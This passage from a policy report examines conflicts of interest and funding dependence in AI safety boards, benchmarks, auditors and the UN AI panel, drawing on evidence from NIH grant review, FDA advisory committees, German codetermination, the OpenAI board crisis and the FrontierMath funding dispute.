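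ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, has more experience with such rules. It lists as completed a recommendation that its board must respond promptly to formal advice from its advisory committees, saying what it did and why. The board can still reject most of what outsiders propose. In 2019 it approved only 6 of 35 recommendations from a team that reviewed competition and consumer trust. The GAC, the committee through which governments advise ICANN, objected publicly. Its *ICANN Board Consideration of the CCT Review Recommendations* (2019) urged the board to meet the team's leaders promptly and possibly reconsider some decisions. The board kept its power to refuse, but its critics knew which recommendations it had refused and could press for an explanation.

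Advisers also need to see the board's papers before it decides. Crisis Text Line's ethics committee couldn't have questioned the Loris deal if nobody had mentioned it. GIFCT's staff must share "relevant" board materials with its advisory committee in advance, but the staff judge what is relevant. The board must also provide summarised minutes. In 2023 the committee suggested that the board say which decisions it considered too confidential to share. This would be useful because advisers would at least know that a decision existed and could ask about it.

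Appointments probably matter most, because a board that chooses its own critics can choose mild ones. GIFCT's committee elects its chair and proposes new members, but the board writes the chair's job description and endorses the appointments. GIFCT also pays the chair and employs the committee's secretariat. Paying the chair is reasonable, since otherwise only people with a generous employer could spare the time. The code of conduct is more worrying, because it lets two-thirds of the committee expel a member for, among other things, damaging GIFCT's reputation, and someone who exposed a serious fault in the database might well do that.

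A quota for civil society does little good if the board can work as usual while the seats are empty. GIFCT could bar its board from changing the criteria for the database until enough of the civil society seats on its new council are filled. The companies would then have a reason to find new advisers quickly and to keep the ones they had.

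## Whether interested experts make better or worse decisions

All four views depend partly on how well people decide questions in which they have a stake. The director who asked for a month to recheck the benchmark's questions knew more about the model than anyone else in the room, and also had the most to gain from a delay. Economists and medical researchers have tried to measure whether such knowledge or such a stake matters more, mostly by studying committees that award research grants or advise on new drugs. None of the studies below was of an AI safety board, so the relevance of each depends on how closely its setting resembles that of such a board.

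### Bias and scatter

A small model with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. Suppose a board has to estimate how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers. A person's estimates can have a bias, which means that on average they miss in one direction. They can also scatter widely around their own average, which statisticians measure by the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If we score each estimate by the square of its error, so that large mistakes count for much more than small ones, then:

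expected squared error = bias² + variance

An outsider with no stake has no bias but doesn't know much about chatbots, so their estimates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Their expected squared error is 0 + 9 = 9. An insider from the company that makes the chatbot guesses 2 points too low on average, but with a standard deviation of only 1. The insider's expected squared error is 4 + 1 = 5, so the insider is the better judge despite the bias. This remains true until the bias reaches about 2.83 points, when the insider's expected squared error is 8 + 1 = 9, the same as the outsider's.

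The answer changes when several people average their estimates. Independent errors partly cancel, so averaging five estimates divides the variance by five, but it does not reduce a bias that all five share. The average of five outsiders' estimates therefore has an expected squared error of 9/5 = 1.8, compared with 4 + 1/5 = 4.2 for five insiders. The table also covers mixed boards.

| Insiders on a board of five | Bias of the average | Expected squared error |
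|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.28 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 3.08 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 4.20 |

With these numbers, one insider is slightly better than none, two make no difference, and three or four make the board worse. Even one does harm if their bias is above 2.83 points.

The model overstates the outsiders' accuracy because it treats their mistakes as independent. Part-time directors mostly read the same staff papers, so they will share any error in those papers. Suppose shared errors make up a third of the outsiders' variance, or 3 of the 9. Averaging then reduces only the other 6, to 1.2, so the board's expected squared error is 4.2, the same as for five insiders.

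The model also leaves out discussion between members. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) uses meeting transcripts to study the committees that advise the US government on new drugs, and finds that deliberation makes their decisions significantly more accurate. An insider who explains a fault in the test questions can improve everyone else's estimates, even without a vote. But the insider may also pass on their bias.

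In the simple model, seating a developer who wants lenient grades next to an insurer who wants strict ones cancels out their biases, provided that both report their estimates honestly. Experts who want to influence the outcome may not do so. *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* (Ambrus, Baranovskyi and Kolb, 2021) studies a more realistic model in which a decision-maker relies on biased experts. In that model, adding a second expert can help even if that expert is at least as biased as the first, but the decision-maker would prefer two experts with the same bias to two with opposite biases.

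### Grant reviewers at the National Institutes of Health

The economist Danielle Li has made the most direct attempt to measure bias and expertise separately, by studying grant review at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Committees of working scientists score the applications. They know most about research close to their own, but may also want their own field to get the money.

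*Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013) starts with a model of a reviewer who benefits personally when an application in their own field succeeds. Suppose a committee wants to fund every project worth at least 70 points, and the reviewer's personal benefit is worth 5 points. The reviewer will recommend anything above 65. The committee only hears "yes", so it can't tell a 67 from a 90, but it will still take the advice if the reviewer's knowledge makes up for the occasional 67. If the reviewer's benefit is too large, the committee stops taking the advice. Other board members could likewise stop listening to a company director who finds a fault in the test every time their employer does badly.

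Li then examined 93,558 applications that NIH committees had considered between 1992 and 2005. Li treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. But reviewers are more likely to cite good scientists, so a simple comparison would not have separated the effect of closeness from that of quality. Each committee has permanent members, who serve for four years and do most of the initial scoring, and temporary members, who have similar scientific records but less influence. Li therefore compared applicants who were close to the same total number of reviewers, and checked whether applicants did better when more of those reviewers were permanent members.

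Li also needed to know how good each application was, including those that got no money. Scientists who apply for these grants have often nearly finished some of the research, and they tend to publish it whether or not they win. Li therefore found articles that each applicant published on the topic of the application within a year of the review, too early for the grant to have paid for them. She then counted how often other scientists later cited those articles.

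Each additional permanent member who was close to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of a grant by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 21.4%. About 0.5 points of this came from bias, which helped good and bad applications alike. An applicant would gain as much as those 0.5 points by improving the proposal by a quarter of a standard deviation. But the committee's decisions were also over 50% more responsive to the quality of an application when a permanent member was close to the applicant.

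To compare the two effects, Li recalculated the decisions as if the permanent members had not been close to any applicant. About 2,500 decisions changed, and the projects that would then have won grants produced 2% to 3% fewer publications and citations than the real winners. So the committees did slightly better with their interested experts than they would have without them. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), is a little more cautious and concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

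This is good evidence that a committee can gain from interested experts, but the reviewers' interests were mild. NIH rules already excluded an applicant's colleagues and co-authors from the discussion and the vote. The interested reviewers who remained might gain some attention for their field, but their salaries didn't depend on the result. They were also outnumbered, since the average applicant was close to only two of the about 30 reviewers at each meeting. Li's findings therefore support giving a seat to a researcher who is too fond of their own method of testing models, but they are weak evidence on whether an employee should vote on their employer's grade.

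Some of the harms of bias would not show up in citation counts. According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li worries that a field that looks like a club may put off minority students or students from rural universities. Similarly, a start-up might decide not to submit its model to a benchmark that its largest competitors help run.

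Li also found that some committees were much better than others. On the median committee, an application one standard deviation better was 6.3% more likely to win a grant. On a committee at the 75th percentile, it was 13.3% more likely to win, while on the worst quarter to third of committees, better applications were less likely to win. Ignoring close relationships would have lowered the median from 6.3% to 4.7%, a small change compared with the gap between a typical committee and a good one. A safety organisation may therefore gain more from choosing capable directors than from perfecting its rules on who counts as interested.

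Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals in a university grant competition, and found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. Perhaps they were better at spotting flaws in those proposals. If so, a company's head of safety might be one of the harshest critics of a badly designed test, at least when the employer has no stake in the result.

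### Drug advisers with ties to one company or several

Financial interests are closer to what worries critics of contributor seats. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs can go on sale in the United States, and asks committees of outside experts to hold advisory votes on many of the harder cases. Many of these experts also do paid work for drug companies, and the FDA lets some of them take part anyway.

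Pham-Kanter (2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. On a typical committee, about 13% of those attending had declared a financial interest, most often consulting work or shares. The New York Times' *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) turned the results into probabilities. Members voted for the company whose drug was under review 52% of the time overall, 63% of the time if their only financial ties were to that company, and 84% of the time if they served on an advisory board for that company alone.

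According to the Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016), committee members with ties to both the company whose product was under review and its competitors voted much like members with no ties. Members who had received fees from both were less likely than those without ties to favour the company.

The evidence for a bias is only moderately strong. If exclusive ties made no difference, chance would still produce a gap as large as the overall one about 3 times in 100, and Pham-Kanter tested several kinds of tie, which makes a chance finding more likely. The evidence on advisory boards is stronger, since chance would produce a gap that large only about 5 times in 1,000. But we can't tell from the votes why these members were more favourable. A doctor may join a company's advisory board because they already think well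 of its drug, and they may be right about it.

People with ties to several companies may be less biased because their interests cancel out. If the FDA approves one company's drug, its competitors lose sales, so a committee member who works for all of them has no clear favourite. The same would be true when an AI safety board ranks companies' models, but not when it sets the pass mark, because a consultant who works for five AI developers may be fair between them and still prefer an easy test.

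An employee's tie to a company is exclusive and much stronger than a consultant's. The FDA doesn't let company employees vote on its drug committees, where the drug industry's representative may only speak. If unpaid or part-time links to a single company are enough to shift votes, a full salary and shares probably shift them at least as much. AVERI accepts free API credits from six companies, so it is more like the committee members with ties to several companies, although it could still be lenient towards all six.

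### What happened when Congress restricted conflicted advisers

A biased vote can still be right, so some researchers have tried to check votes against an outside standard. *FDA Advisory Committees* (Cooper and Golec, 2015) compares committee members' votes with the FDA's final decisions and the stock market's expectations. Members with conflicts of interest were around 40% less likely than other members to disagree with an eventual FDA approval. The share of conflicted members on a committee had no effect on whether its advice matched the FDA's decision.

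This is a weak test, because the FDA had heard the committee's advice before it decided. The study also came from the Searle Civil Justice Institute at George Mason University, whose board of overseers helps choose topics and reviews every report. One overseer was a lawyer at Pfizer. Nothing in the report suggests that this lawyer changed anything, but a reader who knows about the seat will trust the findings a little less, as critics of company seats would predict.

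*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found that how conflicted members voted depended on what counted as a conflict. Under the FDA's narrow definition, they were slightly more likely to vote for approval, but under a broader definition they were significantly less likely to. Members' level of expertise predicted their votes better than their financial ties did.

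The article also examined a law that Congress passed in 2007, which effectively excluded most conflicted members. Cooper and Golec found that the average expertise of committee members fell sharply and that committees became more likely to vote for approval, although Congress had hoped to make them less compliant. This may be because company presentations more easily persuaded members who knew less about a disease. But the article compared votes before and after the law, and the drugs may also have changed.

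The finding is a warning for an AI benchmark that removes everyone with ties to industry from its board, because few other people have trained a large model. A board of intelligent outsiders might accept a company's explanation of a bad result when an engineer from a rival would have seen through it. FDA advisers seem to share this concern. *Conflicted scientists* (McComas, 2005) found that many of those surveyed were more troubled by colleagues who lacked expertise than by colleagues with minor conflicts of interest. Some of them presumably had minor conflicts themselves, so they were not neutral judges.

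*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand) reviewed 18 studies of these committees and found mixed evidence on whether conflicts change members' votes. The evidence was much clearer for members of the public who speak at the meetings. Speakers with a financial conflict had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of giving favourable testimony. Companies may be paying people to say what they already believed, such as patients the drug had helped, but a committee that heard only from these speakers would get a lopsided picture of the drug.

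Letting interested parties speak but not vote doesn't make what they say any less biased, but it makes the bias easier to handle, provided that they disclose who pays them and the board also hears from someone else.

Representatives of affected people can also have conflicts of interest. Some of the patient and consumer representatives on FDA committees come from advocacy groups that drug companies fund. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) point out in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the FDA has given less attention to these representatives' conflicts than to those of scientists. An AI safety board that gives a seat to a users' group should ask who funds the group.

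### Company money and drug trials

The largest body of evidence on financial interests concerns company-sponsored research. Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed it in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) for Cochrane, a network that summarises medical evidence. They drew on 75 studies, which, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, compared more than 8,000 trials. Trials sponsored by a drug or device maker were 27% more likely than others to find that the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

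*How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that an earlier version of the review, covering 48 studies, had also found that sponsored research was less likely to detect harms. By 2017, Lundh and colleagues considered the evidence on harms too limited to be sure of this.

Sponsored trials appeared no sloppier than others by the usual standards, and if anything were better at concealing from patients and doctors who was getting which treatment. But a company can get a flattering result from a well-run trial by choosing a weak rival drug for comparison, or by measuring the outcome on which its own drug does best. A safety benchmark can have the same problem. Even with fair questions and accurate scoring, most models will look safer than they are if the board has left out skilled attackers or long conversations.

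Similar patterns appear in meta-analyses, which combine the results of many trials. *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* found that 40% of those with industry support recommended the new drug without reservation, compared with 22% of the others. That gap could have been due to chance, but an earlier comparison by the same researchers, which closely matched drugs and diseases, found a statistically significant gap. The article also cites a survey of 124 meta-analyses of drugs for high blood pressure. Meta-analyses with financial ties to just one company were more likely to favour that company's drug, which fits Pham-Kanter's finding about advisers with a single tie.

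These studies apply best to a company that pays for its own audit and helps decide what the auditor examines. They apply less well to a board seat, because a sponsor can shape a whole trial, while one director among nine has to persuade four others to win a vote. A board where companies hold most of the votes is closer to a sponsor, since it can choose which hazards to test, the pass mark and how the results are published.

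### Directors from related industries

Research on ordinary companies is more encouraging for supporters of contributor seats. In *Board Expertise*, Dass, Kini and colleagues (2014) studied directors who also work for, or sit on the board of, a company in an industry that supplies the firm or buys from it. An example would be a car manufacturer's executive on the board of a steelmaker. These directors are the nearest business equivalent of a data provider or commercial partner on the board of a safety tool.

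Dass and colleagues found that such directors improved firms' value and performance, especially when the firm had trouble getting information about the related industry. They also helped firms cope with shocks in those industries and turn their spending back into cash more quickly. But companies choose their directors. A well-run steelmaker may find it easier to recruit a busy car executive, and the director would then get some of the credit for success the firm would have had anyway.

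A bigger difference is what the boards are for. The car executive is there to help the steelmaker prosper, which usually suits the car company too, because it needs a reliable supplier. A company on the board of an incident register may likewise benefit when the register works well, if it uses the register to make its own products safer. But a company on the board of its own examiner may benefit if the examiner does its job badly. The research therefore supports seats for partners more strongly on boards that run shared tools than on boards that judge companies.

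Business law also treats some experts as too risky to have on a board. The people who know most about a firm's industry work for its competitors, but *Do Directors from Related Industries Help Bridge the Information Gap?* (Dass, Kini and colleagues, 2014) explains that American antitrust law prohibits firms from taking directors from those competitors. Directors from related industries are a partial substitute. A benchmark doesn't compete with AI developers, so this rule wouldn't normally stop it from taking directors from them, but taking directors from several developers would put rivals on the same board.

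Some of the benefit may come from advice rather than votes. *Directors’ Informational Role in Corporate Voluntary Disclosure* found that firms with more directors from related industries made more accurate forecasts, particularly in uncertain times. This also held in firms where these directors were unlikely to be supervising the managers, which suggests they helped by supplying information. An observer or a good advisory committee could presumably supply much of the same information.

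Some experts have no current stake in the industry they know. *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring* found that companies manipulated their earnings less when their audit committees included independent directors with experience of the industry. The equivalent on a safety board would be an engineer who left an AI company some years ago and has sold their shares. Such people are scarce and their knowledge goes out of date quickly, but they offer some of an insider's accuracy without most of the bias.

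### Worker directors in Germany

German law gives employees a third of the seats on the supervisory boards of many medium-sized companies. Worker directors have an interest in higher wages, and economists have long worried that these directors would use their seats to take money that the company should invest. A change in the law in August 1994 made it possible to test this. Stock corporations founded from then on with fewer than 500 employees no longer had to reserve seats for workers, while those founded slightly earlier still did.

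*Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, compares companies founded just before and just after the change. This is a stronger design than most studies of boards have, because the founding date determined which companies had worker directors. The paper found that worker directors didn't raise wages or give workers a larger share of the gains when a company did well. If anything, companies that had them invested more.

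Later findings are mostly similar. In *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022), Jäger, Shakked Noy and Schoefer reviewed studies from several European countries and concluded that worker representation has no effect or small positive effects on both workers and companies. One of their explanations is that the laws give workers little authority. Shareholders' representatives who hold two-thirds of the votes can outvote the workers.

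This evidence suggests that interested directors don't ruin a company when they hold a minority of board seats. It is less encouraging for people who want seats for those affected by AI, because a benchmark's decisions might hardly change if users held three of its nine seats. Ferreras's proposal for AI companies would go much further than the German one-third rule by letting a separate workers' chamber veto major decisions, so we can't tell from these results how it would turn out.

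They are also weak evidence about a large AI company that holds three of the nine seats on a small nonprofit's board. Worker directors in Germany face shareholders who own the company and are determined to protect their investment. The nonprofit's other six directors may have no personal stake in resisting the AI company, and may worry about losing access to its data.

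## Whether influence comes from the seat or from money, data and access

A nonprofit that fears losing an AI company's data will still fear it if nobody from the company sits on the nonprofit's board. If companies get their way mainly because safety organisations need what the companies supply, barring them from boards may achieve little. In that case, reformers would do better to change who funds these organisations and who controls access.

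### Resource dependence theory

The classic account of this kind of influence is *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), by the organisation theorists Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik. They argued that we can explain much of what an organisation does by looking at the outsiders who supply what it needs. An outsider's hold over the organisation depends on three things:

- **How vital the resource is.** This is partly a matter of how much the organisation uses, but also of whether it could carry on without it. An office spends little on electricity but can't work without it.
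- **Who else supplies it.** A supplier with many competitors has little power.
- **Who decides how it is used.** A supplier that can withdraw a resource at will, or attach conditions to it, has more power than one that the law obliges to provide it.

The table applies these tests to an organisation that evaluates AI models or runs a shared safety tool.

| Resource | How vital is it? | Who else could supply it? | Who decides its use? |
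|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Without it the staff leave within months | Other companies, foundations and governments | The funder if it pays for a particular project, otherwise mostly the organisation |
| Data | Essential to a shared database, less so to a benchmark that writes its own questions | Other platforms for common material, but nobody for one company's logs | The provider until it hands the data over, then whoever the contract names |
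| Model access | Essential for testing a model before release | Nobody, if the model is secret | The developer, unless a law requires access |
| Computing power | Essential for large tests | Several cloud companies, some of which also develop AI | Usually whoever rents it, within the cloud company's terms |

Model access creates the strongest dependence because money can't replace it. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers join assessments voluntarily, so assessors may feel pressure to avoid findings that would lose them access to the next model.

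Developers can also depend on evaluators. A developer that needs a respected evaluator's approval to win a hospital contract can't easily dismiss a bad report, especially if the hospital trusts no other evaluator.

Pfeffer and Salancik also argued that organisations often offer board seats to people they depend on, hoping to secure their support. If companies with seats turn out to be influential, the cause may therefore be that dependence rather than the seats themselves. The most useful cases for separating the two are those in which a company supplied something vital but had no seat.

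### OpenAI in November 2023

In November 2023 the board of a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. Microsoft was the company's largest investor but had no seat on that board. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) recounts what happened after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. By Saturday, news outlets were reporting that the board wanted him back because of pressure from investors and employees. On Monday, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to lead a new research lab. The same day, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened to join them unless the board reinstated both and resigned. By Wednesday, Altman was chief executive again, and of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo remained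 on the board.

OpenAI's employees probably did more than Microsoft to bring about the reversal. The company could perhaps have found another investor in time, but it could not have replaced 95% of its staff. Many employees also had a financial stake in the company, which gave them their own reason to want the crisis over. Adrian Tate and Christian Stadler, writing for Warwick Business School soon afterwards, instead blamed Microsoft's intervention. They thought it hard to imagine a better demonstration that OpenAI's structure had failed to keep corporate interests out.

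Microsoft's clearest contribution was to make the employees' threat to leave believable. Their letter said that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. Without that offer, 670 people would have had to look for work separately, and some might have put off leaving. Microsoft also supplied much of OpenAI's computing power and money and could have threatened to restrict them, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said publicly that it remained committed to the partnership. Microsoft therefore influenced the outcome without a seat, but mostly by strengthening the position of the employees, on whom the board depended even more than it depended on Microsoft.

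Safety organisations are open to the same kind of pressure. A company that disliked an evaluator with 14 staff could offer jobs to the evaluator's four best engineers, and no rule about board membership would stop it.

The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the crisis for OpenAI's new board, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, and not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. This finding counts against the view that investors overruled a board that was worried about safety. It also differs from the account of one source, who told reporters at the time that the crisis had grown out of a conflict between commercial aims and the nonprofit's mission. WilmerHale found that the directors had been entitled to dismiss Altman, although his conduct had not required it, and that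 they had not expected to destabilise the company.

OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and the new directors who commissioned it owed their seats to the crisis, so they had a stake in its outcome. But if the finding is right, the crisis is weak evidence about whether investors would overrule a board on safety, and better evidence of what can happen to directors who have the legal power to make a decision but misjudge how much they depend on the people it affects.

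### FrontierMath and its owner

OpenAI's influence over FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, came from a contract. The research group Epoch AI built the benchmark and, according to its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, approached several possible funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It has the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch can test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

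Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI, because the contract required OpenAI's permission, which Epoch had not yet received. On 20 December OpenAI unveiled its model o3. Fortune (2025) reported that o3 scored just over 25% on FrontierMath in OpenAI's demonstration, while earlier models had scored below 2%. Epoch updated its paper the same day to thank OpenAI for its support, but did not explain who owned the problems or who had the solutions until the following month.

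More than 60 mathematicians had contributed to FrontierMath. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to discuss the problems by email, so they could naturally assume that no AI company would see their work. One of Epoch's contractors complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that many contributors hadn't known about the funding. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply. Besiroglu said that Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, but not which one, and that the contract forbade Epoch to reveal the funder or the funder's access to the data.

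Epoch AI later said the contract had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring their work. The two accounts are compatible if only the company's identity and the details were secret. In that case, Epoch could have told every contributor about the sponsorship without naming the company, but it either decided not to or overlooked it.

Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems. One contributor doubted that even a written promise would help much, since outsiders couldn't easily check whether OpenAI had kept it. Others pointed out that a company can benefit from a test without training on it, by using it to compare versions of a model. Suppose a company has 20 versions that can each solve 10% of such problems, and tries them all on a set of 250. If their successes and failures are independent, chance alone will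 give their scores a standard deviation of about 1.9 percentage points, and the luckiest will score between 13% and 14%. In practice, versions of one model tend to fail on the same problems, so the gain from luck would be smaller. But the company would also learn which changes really helped, and its competitors could not run the same experiments.

The o3 score may still be accurate. Epoch's lead mathematician believed it was legitimate, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test on problems OpenAI hadn't seen. Epoch was still building that set of problems, although Besiroglu's reply had given the impression that it already existed.

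Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they started work, and has since become much more open. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* acknowledges that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, and reports that Epoch found errors in 42% of the problems and corrected or removed them in June 2026. Its *Our Funding* lists paid work for AI companies, including an audit of FrontierMath's data for OpenAI in 2026 and an evaluation of Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician" on the benchmark. The list may leave out jobs worth less than $30,000.

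Epoch also changed what it sells. Companies can pay to use the programs that check solutions to its newer benchmark of unsolved problems, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, and Epoch promises to offer access on uniform terms and never exclusively. This addresses the cause of the problem better than disclosure does. If five companies pay for the same access, none of them gets an advantage over the others, and Epoch can afford to lose one as a customer.

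Barring company directors from the board would not have helped the mathematicians, because OpenAI got ownership, access and a period of secrecy through the contract. But Epoch's dependence on OpenAI's money doesn't fully explain those terms. Besiroglu thought Epoch should have negotiated harder over disclosure, which suggests Epoch had some bargaining power. OpenAI wanted a test that other people would trust, and could not have produced one so easily by itself.

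### The UN panel and its members' funders

Money can also influence a body through its members. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI from a list drawn up by the Secretary-General. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) lists a research director at Google DeepMind among them. When it created the panel, the UN General Assembly (2025) required candidates to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and to keep doing so if appointed.

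The public can't see most of this information. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) noted in July that the panel had named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions, and had published no declarations of its members' interests. They also thought the emphasis on catastrophic risks from frontier AI in the panel's report matched the research agendas of some of its most prominent members, but said none of this was evidence of capture. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism did not come from someone opposed to the idea.

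The controversy grew on 25 September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Ahmed, the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest. The UN's general defence, in its *FAQ* about the panel, is that members must disclose their interests and serve in a personal capacity, and that the UN does not review or approve their findings.

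Kahl (2026) describes the UN's procedure more favourably in *One Expert, Many Seats*, writing that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on precautions where necessary, including recusal. On this account, the UN could acknowledge conflicts and still have dealt with them. But the public still can't tell which conflicts the UN found, or who steps aside from which discussions.

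Resource dependence theory suggests asking, for each tie, how much the recipient relies on the resource and how easily they could replace it. Suppose a donor with a large stake in Anthropic gives money to a panel member's research institute. The member has little reason to worry about offending the donor if the grant covers 5% of the institute's budget and other foundations would gladly replace it, but a strong reason if it covers 80% and comes up for renewal next spring. A list of donors doesn't distinguish these cases unless it includes the amounts and conditions.

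Tucker and colleagues recommend publishing full declarations of interests, as the European Medicines Agency does in a searchable database, and appointing a standing committee to handle conflicts. They also recommend pooling governments' contributions so that no country pays for a particular piece of work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* traces part of the problem to the founding resolution, which didn't set out how the panel would adopt its rules of procedure. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a plenary of governments decides the rules on conflicts of interest, though this gives governments another source of influence.

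### When the audited company pays

An auditor can depend on an AI company for both access and income. The six companies that signed the White House accord are choosing their own auditors, and an auditor that wants to be hired again next year has a reason to please its client. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million of its $5 million revenue from one developer, and finds a weakness in that developer's safeguards that it could reasonably describe as either "serious" or "moderate". It can choose the milder word to keep the contract, without having to lie.

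*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Andersen overlooked signs of fraud to keep a valuable client. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI audits could turn into "rubber stamping" in the same way if auditors compete for contracts from the companies they examine.

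The best evidence that different arrangements can help comes from a two-year experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less.

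The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the payments and how much from the rechecking. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging an AI company's safeguards. But the result is encouraging because the auditors became more honest even though the factories they audited still had to let them in.

### Other ways to pay an auditor

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company that spent $19 billion would pay $9.5 million, and one that spent $100 billion would pay $50 million. Even $9.5 million would cover most of what AVERI wanted to raise for its first two years. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from companies and civil society. It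 would rotate assessors who work with a single company and give them a protected way to report interference.

The proposal would stop a company from rewarding a lenient auditor with another contract, but the companies could still press the fund to be lenient to all of them, especially if their contributions were voluntary. Much would depend on who governed the fund. Koivula and Tlaie cite the AI Safety Fund as a precedent because it was independent of the companies at first, but the Frontier Model Forum now runs it. A common fund could also end up under the companies' control unless its founders decided in advance who would replace its administrator.

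Appendix G of the auditing paper by Brundage and colleagues considers several alternatives, including a compulsory levy on the industry, which companies would find harder to withhold, and a pool administered by a regulator. A regulator could also assign the auditors and set their fees while companies continued to pay. Companies would then no longer choose the auditors they paid, and no public money would be needed. The regulator would need to know which auditors were competent for each audit, though, since a specialist in biological weapons might be a poor choice to examine a model's effect on lonely teenagers.

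Governments can also pay for assessments directly. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of £66 million. AI companies cannot cut that budget, but a minister can, and a government that hopes to attract AI companies or buy their products may not welcome a harsh report. Public funding therefore works best where the law protects an assessor's budget and its right to publish.

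Brundage and colleagues regard insurers as natural clients for auditors, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. But if an insurer's policy pays out at most $500 million, an accident that does $50 billion of damage costs it no more than one that does $500 million. The insurer may therefore pay for careful checks on common failures and show less interest in rare disasters. Koivula and Tlaie think that AI risks are harder to insure than car accidents because they are systemic, and that insurance will need the support of strong liability laws.

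Businesses that use AI could also pay for audits. A hospital wants to know whether a chatbot gives safe advice, but unless hospitals share the cost of an audit, each may wait for another to pay for it. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any of these funding models yet, because there has been little research on how well they work.

None of them guarantees access either, so independent payment works only alongside laws or customers that give developers a reason to admit the auditor.

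### What a seat adds

Companies with money and data can evidently exert influence without a board seat. But investors would have little reason to ask for seats if money were enough. Fan and Nguyen explain that venture capital firms, which already supply the money a start-up depends on, insist on board seats to reduce their risk. The seats give them a say in hiring and firing senior managers, approving budgets and pay, and deciding whether to sell the company.

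A board seat also gives a funder information it might not get otherwise. Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI but got no proper warning of Altman's dismissal, and it became an observer on OpenAI's board soon afterwards. OpenAI's contract with Epoch gave it FrontierMath problems and solutions. An OpenAI director on Epoch's board might also have heard about rivals' unpublished scores, plans for the next benchmark and how many months of money Epoch had left. Knowing Epoch's finances would have been especially useful, because a threat to withdraw funding works best when the recipient has little money left.

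Influence over hiring may matter even more. A funder without a board seat that disliked an evaluator's chief executive would have to complain to the board, and the other directors could see its motive. If the funder had a director on the board, that director could vote for a more accommodating candidate and cite the candidate's experience. The new chief executive would then make hundreds of decisions that never reached the board.

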